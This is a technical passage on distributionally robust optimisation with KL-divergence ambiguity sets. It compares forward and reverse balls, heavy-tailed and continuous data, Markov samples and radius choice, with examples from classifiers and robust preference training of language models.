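$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\leq r} L_Q(\theta) = \inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r + \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]\Big\}.$$

The two sides are equal because $Q_\lambda$ reaches the bound at the temperature where its relative entropy is $r$. If $r is too large for any temperature to give that relative entropy, the worst distribution is the limit of $Q_\lambda$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero, which puts all its weight on the largest observed loss. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) credits the tilted form to a 2013 paper by Hu and Hong, and points out that the worst distribution reweights the observed samples without adding new ones.

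To compare the weights, suppose that a model has a loss of 0 on 900 samples, 1 on 99 samples and 5 on one sample, and that no loss can exceed 5. At $r = 0.003$, the two balls multiply the weight of each sample by these factors:

| Loss | Number of samples | Forward ball | Reverse ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 99 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.14 | 2.69 |

Here the forward ball puts more weight on the worst sample than the reverse ball does, even though the reverse ball's weights are exponential. Making a rare outcome $c$ times as likely changes its term in the forward relative entropy by $-P_n(i)\log c$. In the reverse relative entropy, the new term is $c\,P_n(i)\log c$, which grows much faster with $c$. The training loss is 0.104, and the robust losses are 0.135 for the forward ball and 0.132 for the reverse ball.

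### A classifier with no mistakes

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ samples, so $P_n$ gives "wrong" probability zero. If $Q$ gives it any positive probability, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)$ is infinite. The reverse ball therefore contains only $P_n$, and its robust loss is zero at any radius. The dual formula gives the same result, because every observed loss is zero and the expression in braces is $\lambda r$, which approaches zero as $\lambda$ does.

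In the forward direction, a distribution with error rate $p$ has $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) = -\log(1-p)$. This is at most $r$ if and only if

$$p \leq 1 - e^{-r}.$$

The forward forecast is therefore $1 - e^{-r}$. At $r = \ln(20)/n$ it equals $1 - 20^{-1/n}$, or about $3/n$. This is the rule of three, which gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure. For 1,000 samples the limit is 0.30%. Chernoff's bound is tight here, because $1 - 20^{-1/n}$ is exactly the error rate at which $n$ samples contain no mistakes with probability 5%.

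If the true error rate $p$ is positive but below $1 - e^{-r}$, the reverse forecast disappoints whenever the sample contains no mistakes. The probability of such a sample is

$$(1-p)^n > e^{-rn}.$$

The probability of a sample with no errors decays at the rate $-\log(1-p)$, which is lower than $r$. The reverse ball therefore fails the exponential guarantee, and a larger radius doesn't help, because the reverse forecast for such a sample is zero at any radius. With $r = 0.003$ and a true error rate of 0.1%, the reverse forecast disappoints with probability 37% at 1,000 samples, while the bound $e^{-rn}$ is 5%. At 10,000 samples the probability is about 5 in 100,000, while the bound is about 1 in 10 trillion. The forward forecast never disappoints at this error rate, because it is never below 0.3%.

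The next table uses $r = \ln(20)/1000$ and compares both forecasts with the exact binomial limit.

| Mistakes in 1,000 | Exact 95% limit | Forward ball | Reverse ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.57% | 0.43% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 1.98% | 1.86% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 12.4% |

After one mistake, the reverse forecast is still below the exact limit. At 100 mistakes, the two balls give almost the same forecast, and raising the reverse radius from 0.0030 to 0.0032 would remove the difference.

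The same problem arises with more than two outcomes. Van Parys and colleagues point out that an outcome can have positive probability without appearing in a finite sample, so the reverse ball can leave out many distributions that could have produced the data. The robust loss over any reverse ball can never exceed the largest loss in the sample, so it is close to zero for a network that has memorised its training set, even if the labels are random.

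Missing outcomes raise the forward forecast only if their losses are high. In an example by Van Parys and colleagues, there are three possible outcomes, with a loss of 1 for the first and 0 for the others, and every observation is the first outcome. The forward ball then contains every distribution that gives the first outcome a probability of at least $e^{-r}$. None of these distributions has an expected loss above 1, which is already the average loss in the data, so the forecast adds no margin.

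Swapping the arguments is not enough if one also restricts the ball to the observed data points. A forward ball with this restriction still gives a forecast of zero for a classifier that makes no mistakes on those points. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the DRO literature often imposes this restriction, following a 2013 paper by Ben-Tal and co-authors.

Another option is to keep the reverse direction but move the centre of the ball. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024) averages the relative entropy of $Q$ to a parametric model over the model's posterior distribution, so outcomes missing from the sample can receive weight. For example, suppose a reverse ball is centred on an error rate of 1 in 1,002, the Bayesian estimate after 1,000 correct answers if all error rates were equally likely beforehand. At the radius used in the table, the forecast is 0.43%,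 which is above the rule of three. But if the radius stays fixed as the number of correct answers grows, the forecast eventually falls below any positive error rate, so the exponential guarantee still fails.

### When the two balls agree

The two balls agree closely when the radius is small and every outcome has occurred often enough. Write $Q = P_n + \Delta$ as before. Expanding the logarithm in the reverse relative entropy gives

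$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n) = \sum_i \big(P_n(i)+\Delta(i)\big)\log\Big(1+\frac{\Delta(i)}{P_n(i)}\Big) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\frac{\Delta(i)^2}{P_n(i)},$$

because the changes $\Delta(i)$ add up to zero. The forward relative entropy has the same quadratic approximation, so both robust losses equal $L_n(\theta) + \sqrt{2r}\,\sigma_n(\theta)$ to leading order.

The difference appears in the next term. Let $\kappa$ be the third central moment of the losses in the sample, which is positive when a few losses are much higher than the rest. Carrying the expansion one step further gives

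$$L_n(\theta) + \sqrt{2r}\,\sigma_n(\theta) + c\,\frac{\kappa}{\sigma_n(\theta)^2}\,r, \qquad c = \tfrac{2}{3} \text{ (forward)}, \quad c = \tfrac{1}{3} \text{ (reverse)}.$$

For the running example, $\kappa/\sigma_n^2$ is 0.8, so at $r = 0.003$ the extra term is 0.16 percentage points for the forward ball and 0.08 for the reverse ball. Neither ball contains the other, because the forward ball includes error rates from 7.84% to 12.48% and the reverse ball from 7.76% to 12.40%.

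The approximation requires each $\Delta(i)$ to be small compared with $P_n(i)$. An outcome seen once in 1,000 samples can violate this at $r = 0.003$, since both balls allow it to become more than four times as likely. An outcome that never occurred has $P_n(i) = 0$, so the expansion does not exist.

If the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ to maintain a fixed confidence level, the direction of the relative entropy matters less as data accumulate. Kuhn and colleagues cite Lam (2019), who showed that the forward ball then gives the least conservative confidence limit for large samples, and Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2021), who proved similar guarantees for a broader class of divergences.

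### Why training methods use the reverse ball

The forward ball is not hard to compute with, but its formula depends on the largest loss on any possible data point. For the 0-1 loss this is 1, but the log-loss used to train most classifiers and language models has no upper limit. An adversary could then move a small share of probability to a point with an arbitrarily high loss, so the forward forecast is infinite. The reverse formula uses only the losses in the sample, so it always gives a finite number when the sample is finite. Its population version can be infinite, so *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) has to assume that $\mathbb{E}[e^{t\ell}]$ is finite for every $t$.

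The weights are also convenient because a programmer can exponentiate the losses in a batch, divide by their sum, and use the results to weight the samples' gradients. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which reweights simulated environments for training an agent, gives this as its reason for choosing relative entropy. As the radius grows, the weights move smoothly from no reweighting to full weight on the worst case, whereas chi-squared weights are cut off at zero. The paper calls the closed form unique to relative entropy. Forward weights also have a simple form, but they make sense only if $\alpha$ exceeds every observed loss, and a single bad batch can break this condition.

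Many programmers simplify further by fixing the temperature instead of the radius. The term $\lambda r$ is then the same for every model, so they can drop it and minimise $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$, which finance researchers call the entropic risk. However, the radius corresponding to a given temperature depends on the losses. For the classifier with 10% error, a temperature of about 4.1 corresponds to $r = 0.003$, while a temperature of 0.1 corresponds to $r = 2.3$ and puts 99.96% of the weight on the mistakes.

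The entropic risk of a sample is also biased. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) show in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* that it is below the population's entropic risk on average, because the logarithm is concave. In their insurance example, the average loss is 2.4 and the true entropic risk at a temperature of 0.5 is about 3.3. Even with 500 samples, the estimate was often much too low for the most risk-averse insurers. A robust criterion computed from a sample can therefore be too optimistic itself, although this bias doesn't imply disappointment, which requires the estimate to be below the average loss.

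### What recent methods claim

When robust methods for training language models on human preferences use relative entropy, they mostly use the reverse ball. A common starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the answer people preferred more likely. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average loss over pairs with the worst-case average loss over a reverse ball. Its algorithm, KLDPO, weights each pair by exp(loss/τ), where τ is a fixed temperature.

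Their theorem shows that the parameters learned from $n$ pairs approach those that minimise the worst-case loss around the true distribution, with an error of order $n^{-1/4}$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. The theorem assumes that the log-probabilities of answers are linear in known features, apart from a normalising term, and that the data cover all directions of the feature space. It also assumes a fixed radius, whereas the algorithm fixes the temperature. It does not bound the probability that the robust training loss is below the loss on new data.

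Xu and colleagues aimed to train a model that still works when its users' preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the data, rather than to obtain such a bound. In one experiment they trained small models on preferences for texts expressing fear and tested them on preferences that shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones, and KLDPO did better after a large shift. On public benchmarks, KLDPO at a temperature of 0.01 raised the instruction-following score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.62 to 0.75 but lowered its multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36.

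Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, also use the reverse direction and target shifts in preferences. They prove that the squared parameter error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$, as in non-robust training, and that the same holds for KLDPO. This rate is much faster, but it still describes how well one can estimate the robust model's parameters.

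Other recent methods differ mainly in how they set the temperature. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies the reverse ball to short spans of text. It keeps the radius fixed and solves for the temperature at every update, as the dual formula requires. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) either learns the temperature along with the model or recomputes it at each step, and reports that a version without this adjustment did substantially worse.

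For these purposes, the reverse ball has a separate justification. If the future population is a reweighted version of the training population, with some groups of users more common and others rarer, it makes sense to reweight the samples. The radius then represents the size of the expected shift and need not match a decay rate. Reweighting does not protect groups that are missing from the data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that it also cannot correct preference labels that are systematically wrong.

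Some methods use other sets. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects against shifts in the prompts with a total variation ball, and its theory concerns the convergence of the training algorithm. Dr. DPO, a 2025 method by Wu and co-authors, also calls itself distributionally robust, but its weights go the other way. As *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, in order to limit the influence of mislabelled ones. Its objective,

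$$-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta}\big],$$

is never higher than the average training loss. Whatever its merits against noisy labels, it would be a worse forecast of the loss on new data than the training loss itself.

The forward ball is more common in work on sequential decisions. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses it, under the name Burg entropy, for planning when the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain. The paper reduces a key step of the calculation to a search over one number. Deep learning work mostly uses the reverse ball, and the main exception is the holistic robust training of Bennouna and colleagues.

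## What do bounded support and independent, large samples contribute?

The guarantee for the forward ball assumes that the loss has a known upper limit, that the data take finitely many values, and that the samples are independent and numerous. Without the upper limit, no finite forecast is safe. With continuous data, the guarantee for one fixed model holds almost unchanged, but a guarantee for all models at once needs a larger ball. For images, the bound on that larger ball is useless at any feasible sample size. Dependent samples need a different rate function.

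### Losses without an upper limit

Take any possible data point $z$, whether or not it is in the sample, and let $\delta_z$ be the distribution that always produces it. The mixture

$$Q = e^{-r}P_n + (1-e^{-r})\,\delta_z$$

gives every sample at least $e^{-r}$ times its empirical weight, so $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) \leq r$ and $Q$ belongs to the forward ball. The robust loss is therefore at least

$$e^{-r}L_n(\theta) + (1-e^{-r})\,\ell(\theta,z).$$

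At $r = 0.003$, the ball allows a distribution to put about 0.3% of its probability on any single outcome, so the robust loss is infinite when the loss has no upper limit. The guarantee still holds, but only because an infinite forecast can never be too low.

A high limit on the loss, even a finite one, can also raise the robust loss without any change in the sample. Suppose a sample contains 900 losses of 0 and 100 losses of 1, as in the running example, but losses up to $B$ are possible. At $r = 0.003$, the robust loss stays at 0.125 as long as $B$ is below about 4.5. It is 0.134 for $B = 10$, 0.40 for $B = 100$ and 3.1 for $B = 1{,}000$.

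Another method of forecasting would not avoid the problem. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no useful confidence limit for a mean exists if all distributions with a finite mean are possible. Suppose a method computes an upper limit $U$ from $n$ samples, and $U$ is at least the true mean with probability 95% for every such distribution. Let $P$ be a distribution of losses, and let $P'$ be the same distribution except that with a small probability $p$ it replaces the loss by a huge number $M$. The $n$ samples from $P'$ contain no replaced losses with probability $(1-p)^n$, so for small $p$ they almost always look exactly like samples from $P$. But the mean of $P'$ grows with $M$ without limit, so $U$ must be enormous with probability about 95% under $P$ too. Letting $p$ shrink and $M$ grow shows that $U$ is infinite with probability at least 95%. This is true even if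 no loss under $P$ exceeds 1, because the limit must also hold for distributions under which losses do.

The same construction rules out an exponential guarantee. If $p < 1 - e^{-r}$, the probability that a sample contains no replaced losses is above $e^{-rn}$, and a large enough $M$ puts the mean above any finite forecast. The upper limit on the loss has to come from outside the data, because Liu and colleagues prove that a forecast which never exceeds the largest loss in the sample fails at every positive decay rate, even when the loss is bounded.

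A known limit on the mean of the squared loss would also bound what rare outcomes add to the expected loss. If $\mathbb{E}[\ell^2] \leq B_2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that outcomes with total probability $p$ contribute at most $\sqrt{pB_2}$. With $B_2 = 1$, the 0.3% of probability that the ball leaves free can then add at most 0.055. But $B_2$, too, cannot be determined from a sample.

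### Heavy tails

Unbounded losses are less of a problem for a single distribution. If losses cannot be negative and have a finite mean, Chernoff's bound still shows that the probability of underestimating the population loss by a fixed margin falls exponentially with the sample size, but the rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a model has a loss of 10,000 on one case in 10,000 and no loss otherwise. Its population loss is 1, but its training loss is zero with probability 90% at 1,000 samples and still 37% at 10,000.

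Exponential decay fails on the side where the tail is heavy. Suppose a loss exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t \geq 1$, which gives a mean of 1.5. The average of $n$ such losses exceeds the mean by 1 if a single loss is larger than about $n$, which has probability about $n \cdot n^{-3} = n^{-2}$. That is one in a million at 1,000 samples and one in 100 million at 10,000. The logarithm of this probability, divided by $n$, tends to zero, so the exponential decay rate is zero.

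These are overestimates, so they do not count as disappointment, though they can make ERM reject the best model. In finance, however, the loss is often the negative of the profit. If profits have this heavy tail, a few lucky gains can make a bad investment look good, and the probability of disappointment falls only like $n^{-2}$.

### Is cross-entropy bounded?

The log-loss, or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label, so in general it has no upper limit. Bennouna and colleagues nevertheless assume a bounded loss and give cross-entropy on neural networks as an example.

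For a single network with finite weights and inputs from a closed and bounded set, the loss has a maximum because the network's outputs are bounded. But the maximum differs between networks and may be high. If the raw scores of two labels can differ by 50, the loss can reach 50. At $r = 0.1$, one of the radii in Bennouna and colleagues' experiments, the robust loss is then at least 4.8, compared with a loss of 2.3 for a network that gives ten labels equal probability.

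Mixing the network's output probabilities with a uniform distribution lowers the maximum loss. With 99% weight on the network's probabilities and 1% on a uniform distribution over the ten labels, every label gets at least 0.1%, so the loss cannot exceed $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. The mixing raises the loss on any example by at most 0.01.

### Continuous data and one fixed model

When data are continuous, no single value has positive probability. The empirical distribution puts all its weight on the $n$ sample points, which have probability zero under $P$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|P)$ is infinite. The forward ball therefore contains the true distribution $P$ with probability zero, whatever the radius and the sample size. Every distribution in the ball puts at least $e^{-r}$ of its probability on the sample points, which is 99.7% at $r = 0.003$. The finite-outcome proof fails at its first step, because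 that step requires $P$ to be in the ball.

For a fixed model, the forecast is high enough if the ball contains any distribution with an expected loss of at least $L(\theta)$, even if it does not contain $P$ itself. Van Parys and colleagues showed that the exponential rate still holds in this case, but they did not give a bound for finite samples.

Research on multi-armed bandits supplies that bound. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, and many strategies rely on an upper confidence limit for each average. Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, use the largest mean over a forward ball as this limit, which is the robust loss under another name. They proved that it covers the true mean with high probability for any bounded distribution. For losses between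 0 and 1, the bound is

$$\Pr\big(L(\theta) > \hat L_r(\theta,P_n)\big) \leq e(n+2)\,e^{-rn}.$$

*A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023) states the prefactor $e(n+2)$, where $e \approx 2.718$, and credits it to Cappé and colleagues. Junya Honda and Akimichi Takemura had earlier studied the smallest relative entropy needed to reach a given mean. In *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Finite Support Models in the Multiarmed Bandit* (2009), they assumed finitely many possible payoffs so that Sanov's theorem applied. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2021) credits Honda and Takemura with the alternative formulas for bounded payoffs that later proofs use.

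A bound of this kind follows from the dual formula for the forward ball. With a maximum loss of 1, the forecast is below $L = L(\theta)$ exactly when some $\alpha \geq 1$ satisfies

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \frac{\alpha - \ell(\theta,z_i)}{\alpha - L} > e^{rn}.$$

For an $\alpha$ chosen in advance, the factors are independent and non-negative and have mean 1, so Markov's inequality bounds the probability by $e^{-rn}$. The best $\alpha$ depends on the sample, however, and the prefactor pays for this choice. To calculate it, set $\lambda = (1-L)/(\alpha-L)$, which lies between 0 and 1. Each factor then becomes

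$$(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\frac{1-\ell(\theta,z_i)}{1-L}.$$

This product is the return of an investor who keeps a share $1-\lambda$ in cash and puts the rest in a risky asset. The proof then uses an idea from Thomas Cover's work on portfolios, which is to average the product over all $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Expanding the product gives terms of the form $\lambda^k(1-\lambda)^{n-k}$ with non-negative coefficients. The maximum of each term is at most $n+1$ times its average, so the product at the best $\lambda$ is at most $n+1$ times the average product. The average product has mean 1, so it exceeds $e^{rn}/(n+1)$ with probability at most $(n+1)e^{-rn}$. The product at the best $\lambda$ therefore exceeds $e^{rn}$ with at most the same probability. The prefactor of $n+1$ is slightly smaller than the published one.

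Neither prefactor depends on the number of possible data points, unlike the prefactor $(n+1)^d$ in the finite-outcome bound. With the published prefactor, a 95% guarantee at 1,000 samples requires $r = 0.0109$, and the forecast for the running example is 15.0%. Chernoff's bound gives a tighter forecast of 12.5% because it has no prefactor.

The robust loss can be lower than Chernoff's limit when losses take values between 0 and 1. Suppose half the losses in the sample are 0.05 and the other half 0.15. Chernoff's limit uses only the average, 0.10, and the range, 0 to 1, so it is still 0.125. The robust loss also reflects how little the losses vary, and at $r = 0.0109$ it is 0.111. Cappé and colleagues tested bandit strategies based on both limits and found trade-offs between them, particularly over short horizons.

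### Continuous data and many models

For a finite class, one can multiply the prefactor by the number of models, but for an infinite class the forward ball can fail on every sample. In an example by Liu and colleagues, the data are uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the models form a continuous range, and the loss is continuous in both the model and the data. For any $r$ below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the model that DRO chooses disappoints with probability 1, however large the sample.

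A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let model $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ have the loss

$$\ell(k,z) = \tfrac{1}{2} + a_k \sin(kz),$$

where the amplitudes $a_k$ are positive and shrink to zero. Every model has a population loss of exactly 1/2, because the positive and negative parts of the wave cancel. But for almost every sample there is some $k$ for which all $n$ data points lie near the bottom of a wave. The training loss of that model is close to $1/2 - a_k$. The ball can move a share $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability to the top of a wave, so the robust loss is close to

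$$\tfrac{1}{2} - a_k + 2a_k(1-e^{-r}).$$

This is below 1/2 whenever $1-e^{-r} < 1/2$, that is, when $r < \log 2$. The lowest robust loss is then too low on practically every sample.

This result shows that DRO does need a small addition to its forecast when data are continuous, a question Van Parys and colleagues had left open. The addition can be tiny if the amplitudes $a_k$ shrink as $k$ grows. Finding a wave that fits $n$ points this well typically requires searching up to a $k$ of around $4^n$, so if $a_k = 1/k$, the forecast at 1,000 samples is too low by less than $10^{-600}$.

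If the amplitudes do not shrink, the failure is severe. With $a_k = 1/2$ for every $k$ and $r = 0.003$, some model has a robust loss near 0.3% but a population loss of 50%. This class of sine waves has infinite VC dimension, so uniform bounds on the training loss fail for it too.

### Enlarging the ball

Liu and colleagues perturb the empirical distribution $P_n$ slightly before measuring relative entropy, which they call smoothing. For a small $\delta > 0$, they consider every distribution $Q'$ within Lévy–Prokhorov distance $\delta$ of $P_n$. Each $Q'$ can be made from $P_n$ by moving up to a fraction $\delta$ of the total weight anywhere and the rest by at most $\delta$. The enlarged ball contains every $Q$ for which some such $Q'$ satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(Q'\|Q) \leq r$. Because the moves can spread a point over a small region, this ball can contain continuous distributions.

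Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the closed and bounded set of possible data points, and let $m(\mathcal{Z},\delta)$ be the number of balls of radius $\delta$ that it takes to cover $\mathcal{Z}$. Write $\hat L_{r,\delta}$ for the worst expected loss over the enlarged ball. Bennouna and colleagues show that

$$\Pr\big(\text{some } \theta \text{ has } L(\theta) > \hat L_{r,\delta}(\theta,P_n)\big) \leq \Big(\frac{4}{\delta}\Big)^{m(\mathcal{Z},\delta)} e^{-rn}$$

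at every sample size. The proof covers the space of all distributions with at most $(4/\delta)^{m(\mathcal{Z},\delta)}$ Lévy–Prokhorov balls. These balls are convex, and for a convex set the Sanov bound needs no prefactor, so the proof only has to add up one exponential per ball. Compared with the finite-outcome bound, $m(\mathcal{Z},\delta)$ takes the place of $d$, and the prefactor no longer grows with $n$. Liu and colleagues' version is more cautious and covers the data with balls of half the radius, which gives a prefactor of $(8/\delta)^{m(\mathcal{Z},\delta/2)}$.

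As with finitely many outcomes, the bound does not restrict the class of models. Bennouna and colleagues stress this advantage for neural networks, which often have far more parameters than there are training samples.

Choosing $\delta$ involves a trade-off. As $\delta$ shrinks, the enlarged ball approaches the forward ball, and Liu and colleagues prove that every closed, convex ambiguity set with the same guarantee contains the forward ball. A small $\delta$ therefore makes the forecast only slightly more conservative than necessary, but it makes the prefactor very large. Liu and colleagues also expect the forecast to become very sensitive to $\delta$ when the class of models is complex.

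A large $\delta$ raises the forecast directly. In the running example, a ball with $\delta = 0.1$ allows another tenth of the samples to become mistakes, which raises the error rate from 10% to 20%. Reweighting at $r = 0.003$ then raises it to 23.2%. Small changes to the inputs can raise it further, because an ordinary network may misclassify a slightly altered image.

### How many samples would images need?

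A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which one can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Measure the distance between two images by the largest difference in any of these numbers. A ball of radius 0.1 is then a cube with sides of 0.2, and it takes five intervals of that length to cover the range of each number. The covering number, ignoring the labels, is

$$m = 5^{3072} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{2147}.$$

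The prefactor is $40^m$, whose natural logarithm is about $6.4 \times 10^{2147}$. At $r = 0.003$, the bound on the probability of disappointment falls below 1 only after about $2 \times 10^{2150}$ samples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

Bennouna and colleagues' main theorem gives the probability of success as at least $1 - e^{-rn+O(1)}$. The $O(1)$ term does not depend on $n$, and for these images it is the $6.4 \times 10^{2147}$ above. A union bound over all possible Inception networks is also useless here, but it would replace that constant with a much smaller one, the logarithm of the number of networks, which is about 40 million.

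A defender of the bound can reply that photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of pixel values, since most arrays of random pixels look like noise. If a few numbers, such as an object's position and the light's direction, determined the image, $m$ would be much smaller. The next table shows the case where $k$ numbers between 0 and 1 describe each image, and changing each by at most 0.1 changes no pixel value by more than 0.1. The last column gives the sample size for a 95% guarantee at $r = 0.003$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

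| Numbers per image, $k$ | Balls in the cover, $5^k$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 155,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3.8 million |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 12 billion |
| 20 | $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 3,072 | $1.7 \times 10^{2147}$ | $2 \times 10^{2150}$ |

The reply is reasonable but limited, because 50,000 images would be enough only if each image could be described by two numbers. One would also need to know the smaller set, or at least its covering number, in advance.

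A sharper count of the balls would not solve the problem at this $\delta$, because the enlarged ball probably does not contain the true distribution $P$. After the permitted moves, at least 90% of the weight is within 0.1 of some training image. A relative entropy of 0.003 can lower that share no further than 87.5%, by the same calculation that raises an error rate from 10% to 12.5%. The ball can therefore contain $P$ only if at least 87.5% of new images are within 0.1 of some training image in each of their 3,072 numbers. Photographs of different cars or dogs are rarely that similar. The forecast might still be high enough, as it can be for a fixed model when $P$ is outside the forward ball, but the covering argument would not explain why.

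### Samples that depend on each other

Chernoff's bound and Sanov's theorem multiply the probabilities of separate samples, which is valid only if the samples are independent. Suppose 1,000 test images consist of ten almost identical frames from each of 100 video clips. A classifier with 12% error then gets each clip entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance that it makes 100 mistakes or fewer is 33%, compared with 2.7% for 1,000 independent images. The exponent is a tenth of what it would be if the images were independent.

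When the dependence has a known form, large-deviation theory can supply the right rate. In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current one. Let $\hat\pi(i)$ be the observed frequency of state $i$, and let $\hat T(i,\cdot)$ be the observed frequencies of the states that follow it. If the true transition probabilities are $T(i,\cdot)$, the rate is the conditional relative entropy

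$$\sum_i \hat\pi(i)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat T(i,\cdot)\,\|\,T(i,\cdot)\big).$$

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021) take the worst long-run average loss over all chains for which this rate is at most $r$. The probability of disappointment then falls like $e^{-rn+o(n)}$, where $o(n)$ is a term that grows more slowly than $n$. This holds both for a fixed model and for the model that minimises the robust loss, and it requires only a single sequence of observations. The theory assumes finitely many states and a chain that can move from any state to any other. For independent samples, the rate reduces to ordinary relative entropy.

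The correction can be large. Suppose a classifier is wrong 12% of the time in the long run, but 56% of the time after a mistake and 6% of the time after a correct answer. The probability of observing an error of 10% or less then shrinks exponentially with sample size at a rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.0020 for independent mistakes, so the same assurance takes about three times as much data.

The forecast is also harder to compute, because the set of chains is not convex and a chain with $d$ states has $d^2$ unknown probabilities. Li and colleagues' algorithm finds a stationary point, a chain from which no small change increases the loss to first order. This may not be the worst chain in the set, in which case the computed forecast is below the robust loss and the guarantee does not apply to it.

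### Sampling error and distribution shift

All these guarantees concern sampling error, the difference between a sample and the distribution that produced it. Distribution shift is a change in that distribution between training and use, and collecting more samples does not reduce it.

Offline reinforcement learning involves both. It evaluates or chooses a policy, a rule for acting in each state, from records of what happened under a different policy. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat the two problems separately. They first use a large-deviation rate to find all transition probabilities that could plausibly have produced the records under the old policy. They then calculate the new policy's average reward under each and take the lowest as the forecast. The probability that the true reward is below this forecast decays exponentially at a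 rate equal to the radius, and no other forecast with the same rate is less conservative.

The method works with a single sequence of correlated records, even if nobody knows the old policy, but it requires finite lists of states and actions. The optimisation problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. The running time of the procedure for finding the worst case grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

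We can calculate the effect of the change of policy, but not that of an unknown change in the environment. Suppose that the classifier in the running example is wrong on every hard case and no others, and that hard cases make up 10% of the training source but 15% of cases in use. With $r = 0.003$ and 1,000 samples, the forecast is below the true 15% error rate with probability about 99%. As the sample grows, the forecast settles at 12.5%, and an underestimate becomes even more likely.

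A larger radius can cover this shift, but the radius then no longer equals the decay rate. At $r = 0.02$, the forecast is too low only if the measured error is below about 8.4%. Since the true error on the training source is 10%, the probability of such a sample decays at a rate of 0.0016, less than a tenth of the radius. Bennouna and colleagues avoid this problem by using $r$ only for sampling error and adding two other parameters to their ambiguity set, which limit how far test inputs may move and what fraction of the training data someone may have corrupted.

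## How large should the ball be?

The right radius depends on how rare underestimates have to become as data accumulate. A fixed radius makes them exponentially rare, but the forecast stays too high no matter how much data there is. A radius that shrinks like $1/n$ holds the probability of an underestimate near a chosen level, such as 5%, and lets the forecast converge to the population loss.

With $r = 0.003$, the forecast for a classifier with a 10% error rate settles at 12.5% as the sample grows. Someone who only deploys classifiers with a forecast below 12% would therefore keep rejecting this one, however much data they collected. At 10,000 samples, the bound on the probability of disappointment is $e^{-30}$, about one in 10 trillion, which is stricter than almost anyone needs. A user who accepts a 5% bound could cut the radius to 0.0003, which would lower the forecast to 10.8%.

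### Radii of order 1/n

Chernoff's radius for 95% confidence, $\log(20)/n$, shrinks as data accumulate, but it is about twice as large as it needs to be for a large sample. The smaller radius comes from empirical likelihood, which the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988. Lam (2016) applied it to DRO in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

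Take one fixed model and a forward ball restricted to the observed data points. The distributions in the ball give the model a range of expected losses. The population loss $L$ lies in this range if some reweighting of the sample has expected loss $L$ and relative entropy at most $r$. By the approximation behind the square-root formula, the smallest relative entropy that achieves this is

$$\min_{Q:\,L_Q(\theta)=L} \mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q) \approx \frac{(L_n - L)^2}{2\sigma_n^2}.$$

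Multiplying by $2n$ gives the square of $\sqrt{n}(L_n-L)/\sigma_n$, which is approximately standard normal in large samples. The square of a standard normal variable has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If $q$ is a quantile of that distribution, the radius

$$r = \frac{q}{2n}$$

therefore gives a range that contains the population loss with the corresponding probability. For 95% two-sided coverage, $q$ is 3.84. If only underestimates matter, 2.71 is enough, because each side then misses 5% of the time.

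With 1,000 samples, the one-sided radius is 0.00135. If the model makes 100 mistakes on them, the forecast error rate is 11.6%, compared with a Chernoff limit of 12.5% and an exact binomial limit of 11.7%. With a million samples and the same observed error rate, the forecast is 0.05 percentage points above that rate.

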